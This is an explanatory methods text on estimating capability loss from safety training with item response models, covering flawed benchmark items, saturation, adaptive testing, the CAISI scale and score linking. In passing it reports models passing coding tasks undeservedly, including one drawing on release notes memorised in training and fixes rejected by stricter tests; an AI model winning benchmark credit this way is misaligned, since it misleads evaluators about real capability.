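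Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, distinguish between wrong answer keys, faulty grading, ambiguous questions, and questions that test something other than the intended skill. They warn that when a benchmark is nearly saturated, one or two poor questions can decide the ranking of the best models.

Some of the errors are mundane. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a maths problem whose solution gives the answer as 6, while the benchmark's key has 12 because a script copied the last number in a box. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had it in the equivalent form (√6/18)P. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces wrong labels from older datasets into newer benchmarks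 built from them. Of the items that Land's item response model flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

The physics audit found many flawed questions. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Two points are worth 0.08 logits at the original score and 0.17 at the corrected one. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the same model rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but those two scores are less comparable because the corrected set kept only 116 of the 202 questions. Ansari and colleagues also looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, so flawed questions that it passed even once stayed in.

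OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows why subtracting the estimated share of bad items from 100% can give the wrong ceiling. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real software faults. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. If no model could pass those, the ceiling would be about 84%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%. A two-point drop from that score would then be worth 0.58 logits, compared with 0.12 if the ceiling were 100%.

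But models do pass some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes that it had evidently seen in training. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the ten best systems had together solved 91% of the benchmark by September 2026. Some passes are undeserved, since stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median system's passing fixes. The successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. Some of the benchmark's tests are too strict, while others accept incomplete fixes.

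Subtracting the bad items would overstate the capability loss whenever models can pass them. Rescoring both models on the items that an audit finds valid is safer. The audit should cover items the models passed as well as those they failed, because otherwise a safety-trained model that has only forgotten a memorised fix will seem to have lost coding ability.

### Guessing raises the floor

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. The item response model can allow for this with a guessing parameter g:

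P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

With g at 0.25, the curve runs from 25% to 100% and is flatter throughout. If all items are equally hard, a drop from 50% to 48% is worth 0.12 logits instead of the 0.08 it would be worth without guessing. The correction is large near the floor. A drop from 30% to 28% is worth 0.54 logits instead of 0.10, because only five of the 30 points were above chance.

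A simpler correction is to subtract the chance score before comparing losses. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 76 compressed models on 11 benchmarks. If chance is 25% and a model falls from 30% to 28%, it keeps 93% of its raw score but only 60% of its score above chance. Both corrections assume that a model without the relevant ability guesses evenly among the options. A safety-trained model that declines to answer can score below chance, which is another reason to report refusals separately.

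### How common saturation is

The finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They counted 14 of the 29 as very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth best models with its standard error:

saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is near 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are well separated. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high. On a 500-item benchmark with top scores around 95%, a high index means a gap of about four points or less.

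Four points is a generous allowance because Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items to calculate the standard error, so a 500-item test counts as if it had 22. They chose this to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. With the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little, so the figure of 29 out of 60 depends partly on this choice. A high index also doesn't necessarily mean that scores have reached a ceiling, since the top models may be bunched together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

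Choosing a recent benchmark only partly avoids saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Measuring a capability loss depends on how steeply the score rises with ability at the baseline model's own level, so a benchmark on which the best models all score 97% may still work well for a small model that scores 60%.

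### All-or-nothing marking

The rule for scoring a single item can also create a ceiling. Many coding tasks have a pass mark, and a program that barely passes gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and recorded the quantity that each pass mark is applied to. On one task, every run by three leading models passed, but the programs written by Claude Opus 5 were typically 10.9 times faster than the starting version, while those written by the other two models were 1.3 times faster. A safety method could remove Claude Opus 5's entire speed advantage on this task without lowering its score.

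Raising the pass mark makes strong models easier to tell apart but weak ones harder. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, Dong and colleagues found that the ten best models were statistically tied when a pass meant matching the median human. When a pass meant matching the contest winner, the newer models separated into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem. Graded credit that allowed scores above the human reference separated the newer models into three groups and still ranked the older ones. Graded credit works only where a task produces a quantity to grade, which was true of 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

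All-or-nothing marking was also central to an earlier dispute. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed 137 "emergent" abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In May 2023, as *Emergence* (2025) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. As the chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 35%.

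Later work accepted part of this explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested two continuous metrics on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that performance still rose sharply at a particular level of training loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objected that Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion for a jump was too strict, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have met it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

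The same arithmetic applies to losses. If safety training lowers the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 94%, the score on ten-step problems falls from 60% to 54%. The six-point drop matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, but it comes from a one-point loss on each step.

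## Estimate abilities and difficulties with an item response model

The three-block benchmark had known item difficulties. On a real benchmark, the analyst has to estimate them from many models' answers before converting a drop in score into a drop in ability.

### Build the table of answers

An item response model is fitted to a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. For AI benchmarks, these tables tend to have few rows and many columns. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, has answers from 69 models to the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond, and from 55 models to the 350 items of JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses an unusually large table, with 1,000 open-weight models and all 14,042 MMLU questions.

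The table can have gaps. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that has grown over time. Its table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full, because older models answered earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. An item response model can still place all 72 models on one scale, because it accounts for the difficulty of the problems each model attempted. The analyst should leave the gaps empty, since counting them as wrong answers would make the older models look weaker than they are.

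Running a model several times makes its row more precise, but Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, stress that this is no substitute for adding models, because the precision of the difficulty estimates depends mainly on how many different models answered. Closely related models also add less information than their number suggests. The 1,000 models in the MMLU table include 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) but only 50 combinations of model family and size.

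### Choose the parameters for each item

The most general of the common models gives each item four parameters:

P(correct) = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is the discrimination, g is the guessing parameter, and u is an upper limit on the chance of success, however able the model. The simpler versions fix some of these values in advance. Take a model of ability 1 and an item of difficulty 0, with a = 2, g = 0.25 and u = 0.95 wherever the version allows them:

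| Version | Estimated for each item | Fixed in advance | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | Difficulty | a = 1, g = 0, u = 1 | 73% |
| Two-parameter | Difficulty, discrimination | g = 0, u = 1 | 88% |
| Three-parameter | Difficulty, discrimination, guessing | u = 1 | 91% |
| Four-parameter | All four | None | 87% |

The one-parameter version needs the least data. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, it is special partly because the total score holds all the information about ability, and partly because comparing two test-takers doesn't depend on which items they answered. Since only the total score matters, every item a model newly gets wrong counts the same, which makes a loss of capability easy to explain.

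The second parameter, discrimination, gives more weight to items that separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose half the items in each block of the three-block benchmark have a discrimination of 0.5 and the other half have 1.5. A net loss of six correct answers on high-discrimination items lowers the estimated ability by 0.19 logits, while the same loss on low-discrimination items lowers it by 0.06. This weighting is often sensible, because *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that many low-discrimination items had wrong labels.

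Real items seem to differ in this way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on every one. Within each benchmark, the discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten.

But with few models, some items get high discrimination estimates by chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this by splitting the data at random, picking the 25 most discriminating items in one fit and checking their discrimination in another. These items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which are assumptions about plausible parameter values that pull extreme estimates towards the middle, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

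The guessing parameter, g, is harder to estimate because the data contain little information about it unless some models are so weak that they have to guess. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) leaves it out by default because including it can let different combinations of parameters fit equally well. On a multiple-choice test, the analyst can instead fix g at the chance score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this and estimates two other parameters per item.

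An upper limit below 1 suits items on which even very able models lose marks, for instance because the grader rejects some correct formats. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) fits all four parameters to popular language-model benchmarks. But estimating the limit requires several models in the table for which the item should be easy. Without them, an item with a low upper limit looks much like a hard one. A table of 50 to 100 models can usually support at most one parameter per item, or two with priors and a fixed guessing floor.

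### Fix the origin and unit, then fit

In the one-parameter version, only the zero of the scale is arbitrary. When discriminations vary, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination does not change the predicted chances. The analyst therefore has to choose both before a loss of 0.13 can be interpreted.

Many analysts set the average ability of the models in the table to 0 and the standard deviation of their abilities to 1. The size of a capability loss then depends on which models are in the table. If their abilities have a standard deviation of two logits, a loss of 0.13 logits becomes 0.065, and adding very weak models would make it even smaller. Takayama and Shimizu describe an alternative that fixes the average discrimination and easiness of the items. This is better for measuring capability losses because the items can stay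 the same while the set of models changes.

Some software also multiplies the exponent in the formula by 1.702, as Takayama and Shimizu do. If all discriminations are 1, a loss of 0.13 logits would then be reported as 0.08. Reports should therefore give the exact formula alongside any loss.

There are several ways to fit the model:

- Joint maximum likelihood finds the abilities and item parameters that together make the observed answers most probable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids it because every added model brings another unknown ability, so the item estimates can stay biased however many models there are. The bias shrinks when each model answers many items.
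- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution of abilities, often a normal one, and averages over it while estimating the item parameters.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, which gives full uncertainty estimates but takes a lot of computing time.
- Variational inference approximates the same uncertainty with a simpler distribution and runs much faster.

Fitting speed matters on large benchmarks. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tried to fit a two-parameter item response model to the results of 2,211 language models on each of six benchmarks. The R package mirt, which uses marginal maximum likelihood, worked on the two smallest benchmarks, with 541 and 756 items, but failed to converge on the other four, which had 1,192 to 12,032 items. The Python package py-irt, which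 uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the other methods in their simulations. Their algorithm, which alternates between updating abilities and item parameters, ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative on the real data.

### Check the fit

A fitted model produces ability estimates even when it describes the answers badly. The most direct check is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden answers. Among hidden answers that the model gave a 70% chance of being right, about 70% should be right, for both hard and easy items.

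Simple models can do well by this kind of standard. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* says that one- and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well. This doesn't contradict the rejection of equal discrimination on the eight safety benchmarks, because a test on a large table can detect that an assumption is false even when the error hardly affects predictions. When measuring a capability loss, it is more useful to fit the model with and without equal discrimination and see whether the estimated loss changes.

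Another check is to refit with some models left out. Sun, Yu and colleagues, who estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, did this for the ordinary question sets by dropping each of their 12 models in turn. The new difficulties correlated at 0.97 or more with the originals, which suggests that no single model had much effect on them. But each refit still used 11 of the original 12 models, so the check can't show that 12 different models would have given the same difficulties.

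The standard formulas also assume local independence, meaning that once ability and difficulty are known, getting one item right doesn't help predict getting another right. Groups of similar questions break this assumption. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such dependence among items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using more than 4,000 models. If ten items are near copies, the item response model counts them as ten pieces of evidence about ability when they are closer to one, so its intervals are too narrow.

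### Score the two models with the items held fixed

The analyst should estimate the item parameters from models other than the baseline and the safety-trained model. With those parameters fixed, the analyst then finds the ability that best explains each of the two models' answers.

If the two models were in the table, their answers would affect the difficulty estimates. An item that the safety-trained model newly fails would be rated slightly harder, so the fit would attribute part of the capability loss to item difficulty. This would hardly matter with 1,000 models in the table, but it could with 12. Refitting for each new safety method would also change the scale, so the capability losses from two methods would no longer be measured in the same unit.

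*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* follows this rule strictly. It estimates item parameters from 102 models and excludes the six models under test and their close relatives. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also holds the parameters fixed, so that models from different half-years share a scale, but its original fit includes the models it later scores.

On the three-block benchmark, a one-parameter model makes the scoring simple. The estimated ability is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the observed number. For the baseline's 150 out of 300, that is 0.00, and for the safety-trained model's 144 it is −0.13. The standard error of each ability is about 0.15:

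standard error = 1 / √[sum of p × (1 − p) over all items] = 1 / √46 = 0.147

The change is therefore −0.13 logits. If the two errors were independent, the change would have a standard error of √(0.147² + 0.147²) = 0.21, and the 95% interval would run from a loss of 0.54 to a gain of 0.28.

That interval is probably too wide. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated after accounting for ability and difficulty, which implies that they disagree on about 31% of the items. But a safety-trained model usually shares most of its baseline's mistakes. If only 10% of the answers changed, with 18 correct answers lost and 12 gained, the paired standard error would be 1.8 points, or 0.12 logits, and the interval would run from a loss of 0.36 logits to a gain of 0.10. With any version of the item response model, the analyst can get a paired interval by repeatedly resampling the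 items, keeping both models' answers to each item together, and recalculating the difference.

Neither interval includes the uncertainty in the item parameters, because the scoring treats them as exact. To include it, the analyst can also draw the calibration models at random, re-estimate the item parameters each time and rescore both models. Much of this error cancels in the difference between the two models, since both are scored on the same items.

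### Item information and adaptive tests

The sum under the square root is the test's *information*, which measures how precisely a test locates a model's ability. In the two-parameter version, each item contributes:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of solving it. For a model of ability 0, each middle item of the three-block benchmark contributes 0.25 to the total information, and each easy or hard item contributes only 0.105. The full benchmark provides a total of 46, which 184 middle items alone could match. If those middle items had a discrimination of 2, 46 of them would be enough.

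The same benchmark measures a stronger model less precisely. At an ability of 4, where the expected score is 95%, the information falls to 12.5 and the standard error rises to 0.28. More than four-fifths of that information comes from the 100 hard items.

An adaptive test uses this to choose items during the evaluation. It starts with one item, estimates the model's ability from the answer, gives the model the remaining item that is most informative at that ability, and repeats. A right answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong one to an easier item.

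*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, published in September 2025, tested this method on models during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a two-parameter item response model to results from the 102 calibration models. They then scored between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs in three ways: by accuracy on random items, by ability estimated from random items, and by ability estimated from adaptively chosen items.

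| Procedure | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Ability, random items | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Rank distance measures how badly a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another test of the same skill. Variation measures how much the score jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, relative to its overall rise. Lower is better for both. Most of the improvement in prediction came from estimating ability instead of accuracy. At 500 items, though, the drop in variation came entirely from choosing items adaptively.

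The result partly answers an earlier criticism. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues described item response theory as a "false promise" because existing methods made scores noisier. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* confirmed the problem for two methods that give every model the same small set of items. With 100 items, one of these methods had a variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on randomly chosen items.

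The adaptive tests also included fewer mislabelled questions. A 100-item test on MMLU contained 0.01 on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection. The tests could also stop early. On HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning, the researchers ended each test once its standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Under this rule, one model needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway. Late in another model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag had levelled off while its estimated ability was still rising.

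These experiments tracked models over whole training runs, where ability changes a lot, but a safety method may change it only slightly. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) estimated ability from only 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, with an average error of 0.157 compared with the estimate from all the items. If the scales are comparable, that error would be larger than the whole 0.13-logit loss in the example.

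Short tests can also shrink the difference. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* scores models with a prior on ability, which pulls every estimate towards the average. Ten items with a discrimination of 1 have a total information of at most 2.5. At that maximum, a standard normal prior would shrink the difference between two models by nearly 30%. With the full three-block benchmark, the shrinkage is about 2%.

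When measuring a capability loss, it is better to give both models the same items, chosen to be informative near the baseline's ability. If each model took its own adaptive test, the two would answer different items and the comparison would lose the benefit of pairing. The models used for calibration should also resemble the two being compared. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* excluded post-trained models, and developers usually apply safety methods during post-training, so its published item parameters may not suit a comparison of safety-trained models.

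### The CAISI scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports model capabilities on a scale of this kind. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, by fitting a one-parameter item response model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it was simple and predicted results well. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain.

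CAISI then converted the abilities to numbers that resemble Elo ratings in chess. A difference of 200 points means a threefold change in the odds of solving a task, so one logit is about 182 points.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
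| Software | PortBench | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | – | 63% | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| All | CAISI scale | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

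Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by one point on GPQA-Diamond but by 199 points on the scale, which corresponds to about a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task. The margins in the last row are 95% intervals. If the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 199-point gap is about 160 to 238. The one-point gap on GPQA-Diamond is within the noise, because CAISI later reported a standard error of 2.1 points for DeepSeek's score.

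Most of Opus 4.6's lead comes from other tests. It was 14 points ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), 16 on PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and 17 on ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles). DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on all three maths tests, but by at most five points.

In a one-parameter model, models that attempt the same items rank by their weighted average score. Applying CAISI's weights to the nine published scores gives Opus 4.6 a lead of 7.7 points. ARC-AGI-2 contributes 3.4 of those points, because it is the only test of abstract reasoning and so has a fifth of the total weight. A 7.7-point lead becomes 199 on the scale if the expected score rises by only about seven points per logit, less than half as fast as on the three-block benchmark. Such a slow rise is plausible if the items range from very easy to very hard. The calculation is rough because the fit used seven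 more benchmarks than the table contains.

The choice of benchmarks is therefore open to dispute. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's put it near the older GPT-5. CAISI says that it committed to its overall suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results. The suite also includes two held-out tests, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench.

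An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, gives some support for using such tests. It found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although several of the "private" benchmarks were not fully private. Committing to a suite rules out picking favourable tests afterwards, but it doesn't justify the suite's weights. Among the nine published benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 has a fifth of the total weight and GPQA-Diamond a tenth. Someone who cares mainly about science could defend other weights and would get a smaller gap.

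There are also technical objections to the model. The one-parameter version assumes equal discrimination across items, which the tests on safety benchmarks rejected. Its formula is for right and wrong answers, but PortBench gives partial credit. CAISI ran only a subset of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and estimated the full score from the fit, so DeepSeek's 32% depends partly on the model.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses the same one-parameter formula with 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It describes 400 points as a tenfold change in odds, so one logit is about 174 points. The earlier "threefold" change for 200 points is probably the same scale, rounded from 3.16. On this scale, the 0.13-logit loss is about 23 points, less than the 27-point margin on Opus 4.6's own score.

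The July report also has a separate scale for cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, another open-weight Chinese model, scored close to GPT-5.2 overall but close to the later Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. A single overall ability estimate would hide this difference, and it could also hide the fact that a safety method reduces only one kind of skill.

CAISI used a maths prompt from GLM-5.2's developer. Without it, scores on the maths benchmarks were 5–10% lower, so a change of prompt can easily outweigh a two-point loss in capability. CAISI also switched off the system-level safeguards of the leading US models to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum capability, so the published abilities leave out any capability lost to those safeguards. To measure that loss, an evaluator would have to score each model with the safeguards on and off.

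A third assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), places a model on the scale using very little data. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about developing software exploits. UK AISI and CAISI report a wider interval for that reason. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from having so few tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of cyber work.

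### Few models and many items

Psychologists developed the standard fitting methods for tests with thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred items. AI benchmarks often have far more items than models tested. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how much this matters. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers under three item response models, and tried to recover the true values from those answers.

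One study compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference, and a neural pseudo-Siamese estimator. The neural estimator, from *Lost in Benchmarks?*, trains one network to estimate abilities and another to estimate item parameters. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could handle them, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Leaderboards often have both problems, since they contain clusters of similar models.

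In a one-parameter model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 1 / √(0.25 × number of models), reaching that minimum only if every model has an even chance of success on the item. The minimum is 0.58 logits with 12 models, 0.24 with 69, and 0.06 with 1,000. A standard error of 0.2 requires at least 100 models, and estimating discriminations takes more data than estimating difficulties.

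Related models make the true errors larger. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* treats the overlap among its 1,000 models as harmless for the item parameters, but Takayama and Shimizu warn that related models can violate the independence assumption behind standard errors. If, in an extreme case, the 1,000 models carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the minimum error would be 0.28 instead of 0.06.

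Takayama and Shimizu propose extracting more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct option, not just whether its answer was right. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong answers. However, these probabilities are unavailable for many models, and models that reason before answering may not have a usable one. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two evaluation protocols.

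Imprecise difficulties distort the estimated capability loss less than one might expect from these figures. In a one-parameter model, random errors in 300 difficulties largely average out, and the same errors apply to both AI models. The main remaining effect is that noise makes the difficulties look more spread out than they are, which slightly inflates the estimated loss in logits.

Errors in discrimination are more serious, especially in an adaptive test, because the test selects the items with the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too high by chance. If the selected items' true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the true standard error is about 1.5 times the reported one. At 28%, it is about 3.6 times the reported one.

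If none of the calibration models solved an item, the item response model can't estimate how hard it is, so all such items get practically the same maximum difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* acknowledges that an adaptive test would quickly give a new, stronger model exactly these items, and it proposes updating the item parameters regularly with newer models. An analyst who does this partway through a series of safety comparisons also has to rescore the earlier models to keep all the results on one scale.

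## Link different benchmarks and benchmark versions

Ability losses measured on different benchmarks may be in different units if a separate item response model was fitted to each benchmark, because each fit sets its own origin and unit. Suppose one developer finds that a safety method lowers ability by 0.3 on the scale of one maths benchmark, and another finds that a different method lowers it by 0.2 on the scale of a second maths benchmark. If the developers fitted their item response models separately, these numbers don't establish that the second method reduces ability less.

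A capability loss is a difference between two abilities, so changing the scale's origin adds the same constant to both and leaves the loss unchanged. Changing the unit rescales the loss. If each developer sets the unit by the spread of its calibration models' abilities, the same loss can be 0.2 on one scale and 0.4 on another.

A one-parameter model gives every ability in logits, but losses on two benchmarks are comparable in logits only if the items on both benchmarks separate models equally sharply. If one benchmark's items have half the discrimination of the other's, a one-parameter fit squeezes the abilities into about half the range, and the same loss looks about half as large. Comparing the two losses then requires linking the scales.

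### What equating requires

Moses lists six requirements for equating, the strictest kind of linking:

- **Same construct:** both tests measure the same thing.
- **Same conditions:** the instructions, timing, aids and scoring rules match.
- **Equal and high reliability:** both tests are precise, and equally so.
- **Equity:** test-takers at any given level of ability have no reason to prefer one test.
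- **Population invariance:** the link is the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to estimate it.
- **Symmetry:** converting a score from one test to the other and back returns the original score.

Moses treats these as aims that real tests rarely meet perfectly, and specialists don't all accept the same list. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* points out that the psychometrician Frederic Lord left equal reliability out of his list in 1980, and suggests that equal reliability is more a convenience than a requirement.

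Tests that fall short can still have a weaker link. One kind aligns the two score distributions for a particular group of test-takers. Another predicts scores on one test from scores on the other. The linear versions differ only in the correlation between the tests:

aligned Y = mean of Y + (SD of Y / SD of X) × (X − mean of X)

predicted Y = mean of Y + correlation × (SD of Y / SD of X) × (X − mean of X)

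If the two tests have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8, alignment converts a loss of 0.5 standard deviations (SD) on X into 0.5 SD on Y, while prediction converts it into 0.4 SD. Predicting back from Y to X gives 0.32 SD instead of the original 0.5, so prediction fails the symmetry condition. Predicted losses are also systematically smaller than aligned ones.

Neither linking method measures how a safety method affects the second skill. Both use differences between existing models, and models that are better at maths also tend to be better at coding. A safety method could reduce maths ability without affecting coding, and the link would still convert the maths loss into a coding loss, so a coding test is needed to show whether that loss is real.

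### Which conditions AI benchmarks can meet

Two random halves of a large benchmark come close to meeting all six conditions, while a maths test and a coding test fail the first. Most revised benchmarks fall between these cases. MMLU-Pro, for example, is a harder successor to MMLU, with different questions that have more answer options and require more reasoning.

Some conditions for linking tests are easier to meet with AI models than with students. An evaluator can give both tests with the same prompt, tools and token budget. The same model can take both tests without getting tired or learning from the first, if the evaluator starts each item in a fresh context. Educational testers often have to compare different groups of students, with each group taking only one form of the test.

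Reliability is harder to match, because benchmarks range from 30 items to more than 14,000. Unequal reliability also undermines equity, because a developer who hopes to find no significant loss has a reason to prefer the shorter test, even after a perfect adjustment for difficulty.

Population invariance may be the hardest condition to meet. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) warn that a link between tests that can't be equated may differ between groups of test-takers, and they propose two measures of that difference. Language models differ greatly in their training, so the choice of models used for linking could easily affect the link.

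Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into a single capability index. In an early version of the index, Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had nearly equal values, 114.0 and 113.6, but scored 54% and 84% on GSM8K. Llama 2-13B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B were also close on the index, but scored 34% and 66%. An analyst who linked GSM8K to the index using only the Llama 2 and Falcon models would greatly overestimate the Qwen coding models' index values. For the same reason, a link estimated from ordinary models may not be accurate for safety-trained ones.

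### Connect the tests through shared items or models

One way to link two tests is to include some of the same items in both. These shared items, called anchors, have a difficulty on each scale, and the analyst looks for the conversion that makes the two sets of difficulties agree. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links English benchmark questions to their translations this way, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least across languages. This keeps unstable items out of the link but also makes the anchors look more stable than they would in new data.

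Models tested on both benchmarks can link them even if the benchmarks have no items in common. The analyst estimates each shared model's ability on both scales and matches the abilities instead of the item difficulties. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses shared models within a benchmark. It calibrates large item sets in separate parts, which is possible because the same models answer all the items.

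A third design puts all the answers into one table and fits a single item response model. This avoids a separate conversion, but the table has to be connected through shared models or items. If half the models took only benchmark A and the other half took only benchmark B, lower scores on B could mean either that B is harder or that its models are weaker. Software with priors on ability will still produce an estimate, but the relative position of the two groups will come from the priors.

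Refitting the joint model with new data also changes the scale, which affects tradeoff estimates already published. The remaining design avoids this by keeping the old items' parameters fixed while estimating those of the new ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses this design. It calibrates an anchor set on a panel of reference models, and if a later model is too strong or too weak for those items, it generates new items near that model's level and places them on the existing scale.

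### A worked link

Suppose the first developer's benchmark has scale A, the second developer's has scale B, and the benchmarks share four items:

| Anchor item | Difficulty on A | Difficulty on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.118 | 0.559 |

A mean-and-spread link matches the last two rows:

slope = 1.118 / 0.559 = 2

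intercept = 0.5 − 2 × (−0.25) = 1

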